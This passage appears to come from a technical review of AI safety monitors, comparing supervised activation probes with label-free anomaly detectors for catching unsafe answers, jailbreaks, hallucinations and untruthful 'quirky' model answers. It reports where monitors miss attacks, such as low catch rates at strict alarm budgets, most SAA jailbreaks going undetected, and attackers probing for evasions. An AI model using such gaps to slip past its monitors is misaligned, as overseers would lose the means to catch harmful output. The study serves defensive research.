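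This works because unsafe answers and new harmless ones concentrate in different clusters. On every model, half of the unsafe answers fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell in one to three other clusters. In clusters with few labelled examples, *a* and *b* are pulled towards the values fitted on the whole sample.

The labelled sample contained about 3,100 unsafe answers and about 540 new harmless ones (1% of each group), plus many familiar safe answers. The next table compares FreqMask-KM and the probe at a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe answers.

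| Model | New harmless flagged: before / after repair | Probe | Unsafe caught: before / after repair | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% / 0.2% | 7.0% | 0.0% / 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% / 1.2% | 1.8% | 5.1% / 84.0% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.5% / 1.5% | 4.5% | 13.7% / 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% / 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.0% / 97.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% / 4.1% | 1.7% | 29.5% / 77.7% | 91.1% |
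| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% / 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.4% / 68.1% | 80.0% |

The repaired LearnedMask-LoRA did better still, with a higher AUROC than the probe on all six models. But Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they trained the probe on the same labelled sample. If the probe had more unsafe examples, the repaired detectors achieved similar results with fewer labels. If it had no examples from the new harmless collections, its low false-alarm rates on them would be strong evidence that probes cope better with unfamiliar harmless inputs. The results can't support both conclusions, and an operator shouldn't rely on either without knowing the probe's training data.

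The repaired detector is also no longer label-free. It learns from labelled unsafe answers which clusters are dangerous, and its labelled harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test. The experiment therefore shows that an operator can correct for a new source of harmless traffic after noticing it, but not that the detector would handle the next one. Even with only around ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.730 and 0.892.

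### Jailbreak families that neither detector had met

The study by Tehabsim and colleagues, whose calibration results appear earlier, comes closest to an equal comparison on unfamiliar inputs. MTK and a linear probe used the same training data, 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The malicious prompts were plain harmful requests, so neither detector had trained on any of the twelve jailbreak families. Both thresholds were set using real users' prompts. Each cell shows the average TPR over the twelve families.

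| Detector and budget | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, 5% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe, 5% | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| MTK, 1% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe, 1% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |

With the 5% budget, MTK caught more attacks than the probe on three of the four models. With the 1% budget, the probe led on three models, where it caught 1.8 to 2.9 times as many attacks as MTK. An operator who used the 5% results to choose a detector for a busy service could therefore pick the wrong one.

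MTK's lead at 5% is also less certain because its released seeds gave unusually good results. With three other sets of anchors, its average TPR on Mistral works out to about 47%, below the probe's 50.6%. The probe's result might also have changed with different training prompts, so this only shows that either method could lead on Mistral. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, MTK kept its lead over the published probe result.

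Small differences in the realised FPR also affect the comparison. On Mistral at the 5% budget, MTK flagged 4.8% of normal prompts and the probe flagged 2.8%, so the probe's threshold was stricter. On Vicuna at the 1% budget, where MTK led, it flagged 2.0% of the 500 normal prompts and the probe flagged 1.2%, which is ten false alarms against six.

MTK's malicious anchors are labelled, so this is not strictly a comparison between a label-free detector and a supervised one. The results are better evidence about two ways of using the same labels than about whether to use labels.

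With the 5% budget, the probe caught at most 0.2% of SAA attacks on the three models other than Mistral. MTK also missed most of these attacks on those models, so using both detectors together would still have left most of them undetected.

### Hallucination detectors on another dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues compared supervised classifiers trained on activations with ReDeEP, a detector that doesn't train a classifier. ReDeEP's score combines how much the attention heads copy from a supplied document with how much the feed-forward layers change the prediction. Its settings still come from labelled data, so it is only partly label-free.

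Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned the detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, then tested them on SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. These are the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B.

| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.48 |
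| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Neither kind of detector held up on unfamiliar inputs. One reason is that the RAGTruth scores overstated how well the detectors recognised hallucinations. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. A linear probe can recognise the descriptions perfectly from their prompts, so a classifier trained on the mixture can score well by detecting the task.

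The supervised classifiers had another handicap on the SQuAD test. Dubanowska and colleagues used the layers and settings that had worked best for most classifiers on the RAGTruth mixture, where this shortcut helped. A probe trained and selected on one task at a time might have transferred better, but logistic regression was only slightly better than chance even within each RAGTruth task, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60. When it moved from one task to another, its AUROC was 0.45 to 0.56.

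In another ReDeEP transfer test with Llama-3-8B, settings tuned on RAGTruth gave an AUROC of 0.50 on Dolly, a different set of document-based answers, compared with 0.62 for settings tuned on Dolly itself. In the reverse test, settings tuned on Dolly gave 0.72 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.75 for RAGTruth's own settings. But the 0.72 probably reflects differences between tasks more than any ability to spot a false answer, because even RAGTruth's own settings gave only 0.51 to 0.60 within each of its three tasks.

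Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used for tuning. They include label-free methods because settings chosen on one dataset can fail on another, just as learned weights can.

### Probes trained without truth labels

Some detectors train a probe on labels produced by the model instead of by humans. IRIS, from Srey and colleagues, prompts a model to check a statement step by step and then give the probability that the statement is correct. A small network learns to predict this probability from the activation at the last token of the model's written check. The stated probabilities are unreliable labels, so training partly replaces them with the network's own predictions and penalises overconfidence on labels that may be wrong.

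Srey and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to train IRIS on each of six topics or sources and test it on the other five. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points over these 30 transfers. Changes ranged from a gain of 6.0 points to a loss of 10.5, and accuracy rose in five transfers. Accuracy was far steadier here than in the RAGTruth test, where it collapsed.

The study doesn't show that leaving out labels makes a detector more robust, because its supervised probes weren't tested on a change of topic. On familiar topics, a probe trained on the same activations with true labels was more accurate than the label-free detector on all three collections, by 0.9, 6.2 and 9.4 points. Accuracy also doesn't show how many true statements the detector would flag at a strict alarm budget. Some of the test sets held only about a hundred statements.

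IRIS may be stable because it uses activations from a passage in which the model judges whether a statement is correct. These may look more alike across topics than activations from the statements themselves. With true labels in both cases, switching from the statement's activations to those from the judging passage raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points. A supervised probe on the judging passage might therefore transfer as well as IRIS.

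Another detector in the study, MIND, shows that training without human labels can also fail badly. MIND has a model continue Wikipedia articles and labels a continuation false if its named entities don't match the original. It was about 70% accurate on held-out examples but only 51% to 54% accurate on the three collections. Srey and colleagues suggest that it learned to match names rather than recognise falsehoods. They also ran it on a different model from the one that wrote the statements, which MIND wasn't designed for.

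Semantic entropy probes take a similar approach. They predict semantic entropy from activations, without sampling several answers to every question. Developers can train them on entropies computed from sampled answers, without checking which answers are true. On RAGTruth, Dubanowska and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.714 for such a probe, compared with 0.712 for the rule that uses only the task. That comparison stayed within RAGTruth, so it doesn't show how the probe would do on a new dataset. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the same mistakes as semantic entropy.

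### Quirky models and harder questions

Quirky models allow a cleaner test of labels, because researchers know both the right answer and the wrong one the model learned to give. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to recognise true answers on easy questions under "Alice", then tested them on hard questions under "Bob". They measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each probe recovered:

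recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On average, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best supervised probe recovered 75% of the gap, reaching about 0.79. Two label-free methods each recovered 54%, reaching about 0.71. They look for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite values. All three methods read the same pairs of activations. The label-free ones had some help from labels, which Mallen and colleagues used to decide which end of the direction meant "true". In this test, labels from easy, familiar cases improved performance on unfamiliar ones.

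The same study found that an anomaly detector could tell "Bob" answers from "Alice" ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector computed the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of probes at every layer, using only easy "Alice" questions as normal data. The supervised probe's 0.79 was for separating true statements from false ones, so the two scores don't show which method is better. The 0.95 also comes from a 2023 experiment with only one name on each side, which the detector could exploit.

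EleutherAI repeated the work on Mistral 7B with many names. The best detector fitted only on trusted examples again used the Mahalanobis distance and averaged 0.87. Detection was close to perfect on most tasks but unreliable on questions about science, sentiment and logical implication.

Johnston and colleagues' later comparison included a supervised probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, which they hoped would also recognise "Bob" answers. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. The comparison favoured the distance, which had trusted examples from each task while the probe had none. The probe did well where its training data was relevant. It reached 0.842 on which hemisphere a city is in, but only 0.408 on addition. Placing a city in the wrong hemisphere is more like a popular misconception than getting the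 first digit of a sum wrong.

Their science questions show how unfamiliar normal data can hurt a label-free detector. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test questions. Normal test cases therefore looked unlike the reference data, and the best result on Mistral was 0.642. The mismatch may not be the only cause of this low score, because the questions about city populations had a similar imbalance but a best result of 0.987.

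With access to unlabelled test cases, a detector that looked for directions in which they varied more than the trusted data raised the average on Mistral from 0.816 to 0.936. But this gain depends on anomalies being common. If a share π of cases lies Δ standard deviations from the rest along some direction, they add π(1 − π)Δ² to the variance in that direction. For a shift of 4 standard deviations, that is 4.0 if half the cases are anomalous and 0.0016 if one in 10,000 is. On a service where problems are rare, a new product feature would change the variance far more than the problems would.

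Adding more label-free scores may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a neighbour-based score and 0.99 with those of a sparse-autoencoder score, so the three scores tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Scores based on how changes to attention heads affect the output had a lower correlation, 0.60, but simply combining them with activation scores didn't improve detection.

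### Choosing one or both

How often problems are new matters as much as how well each detector handles them. Suppose a probe catches a share *k* of known kinds of problem and *u* of new kinds, while a label-free detector catches a share *d* of both. If *q* is the share of problems that are new, the probe catches more overall when

*q* < (*k* − *d*) / (*k* − *u*)

Suppose, as an illustrative example, that *k* is 90%, *u* is 20% and *d* is 55%. The limit is then 50%, so the label-free detector is the better choice only if more than half of all problems are new. If *d* rises to 75%, the limit falls to 21%. Real values have to come from tests at the same realised FPR.

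An operator can estimate *u* by leaving one kind of problem out of the probe's training data, testing the probe on it, and repeating this for each kind. To test a label-free detector in a similar way, the operator can leave one source of harmless inputs out of the reference and calibration data and count the false alarms on that source. The operator should run both tests on both detectors, because a probe can also raise false alarms on new harmless inputs. The estimate of *u* will probably be optimistic if future attacks differ more from the known attacks than the known attacks differ from each other.

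A supervised probe is the better choice when there are labelled examples of the main problems and the false-alarm budget is strict. This fits the systems from Anthropic and the Gemini team discussed earlier, which both use supervised probes and have a further classifier or language model check some cases.

A label-free detector suits teams that have no usable examples of the problem or want to find kinds of problem they haven't thought of. The harmless traffic should be narrow and stable, such as requests to a tool that only answers questions about invoices. On a general chat service, new harmless subjects arrive every day, so the detector's alarms should go to reviewers and shouldn't block anyone automatically.

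Using both methods makes sense when the label-free detector catches problems that the probe misses. For example, suppose the probe misses 24 of every 100 problems with a 4% budget, and raising its budget to 5% would catch one more. If a label-free detector with a 1% budget catches 10% of the missed problems, it adds 2.4, so the last percentage point is better given to the label-free detector. Making this comparison requires labelled problems of several kinds, including some left out of the probe's training data.

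Reviewers can also label the label-free detector's alarms, adding confirmed problems to the probe's training data and confirmed harmless cases to the reference data. The operator should then recalibrate and retest both detectors. Chen and colleagues advise against using unsupervised detectors alone in place of supervised safety systems. An attacker who can keep trying new inputs may find some that evade one or both detectors.
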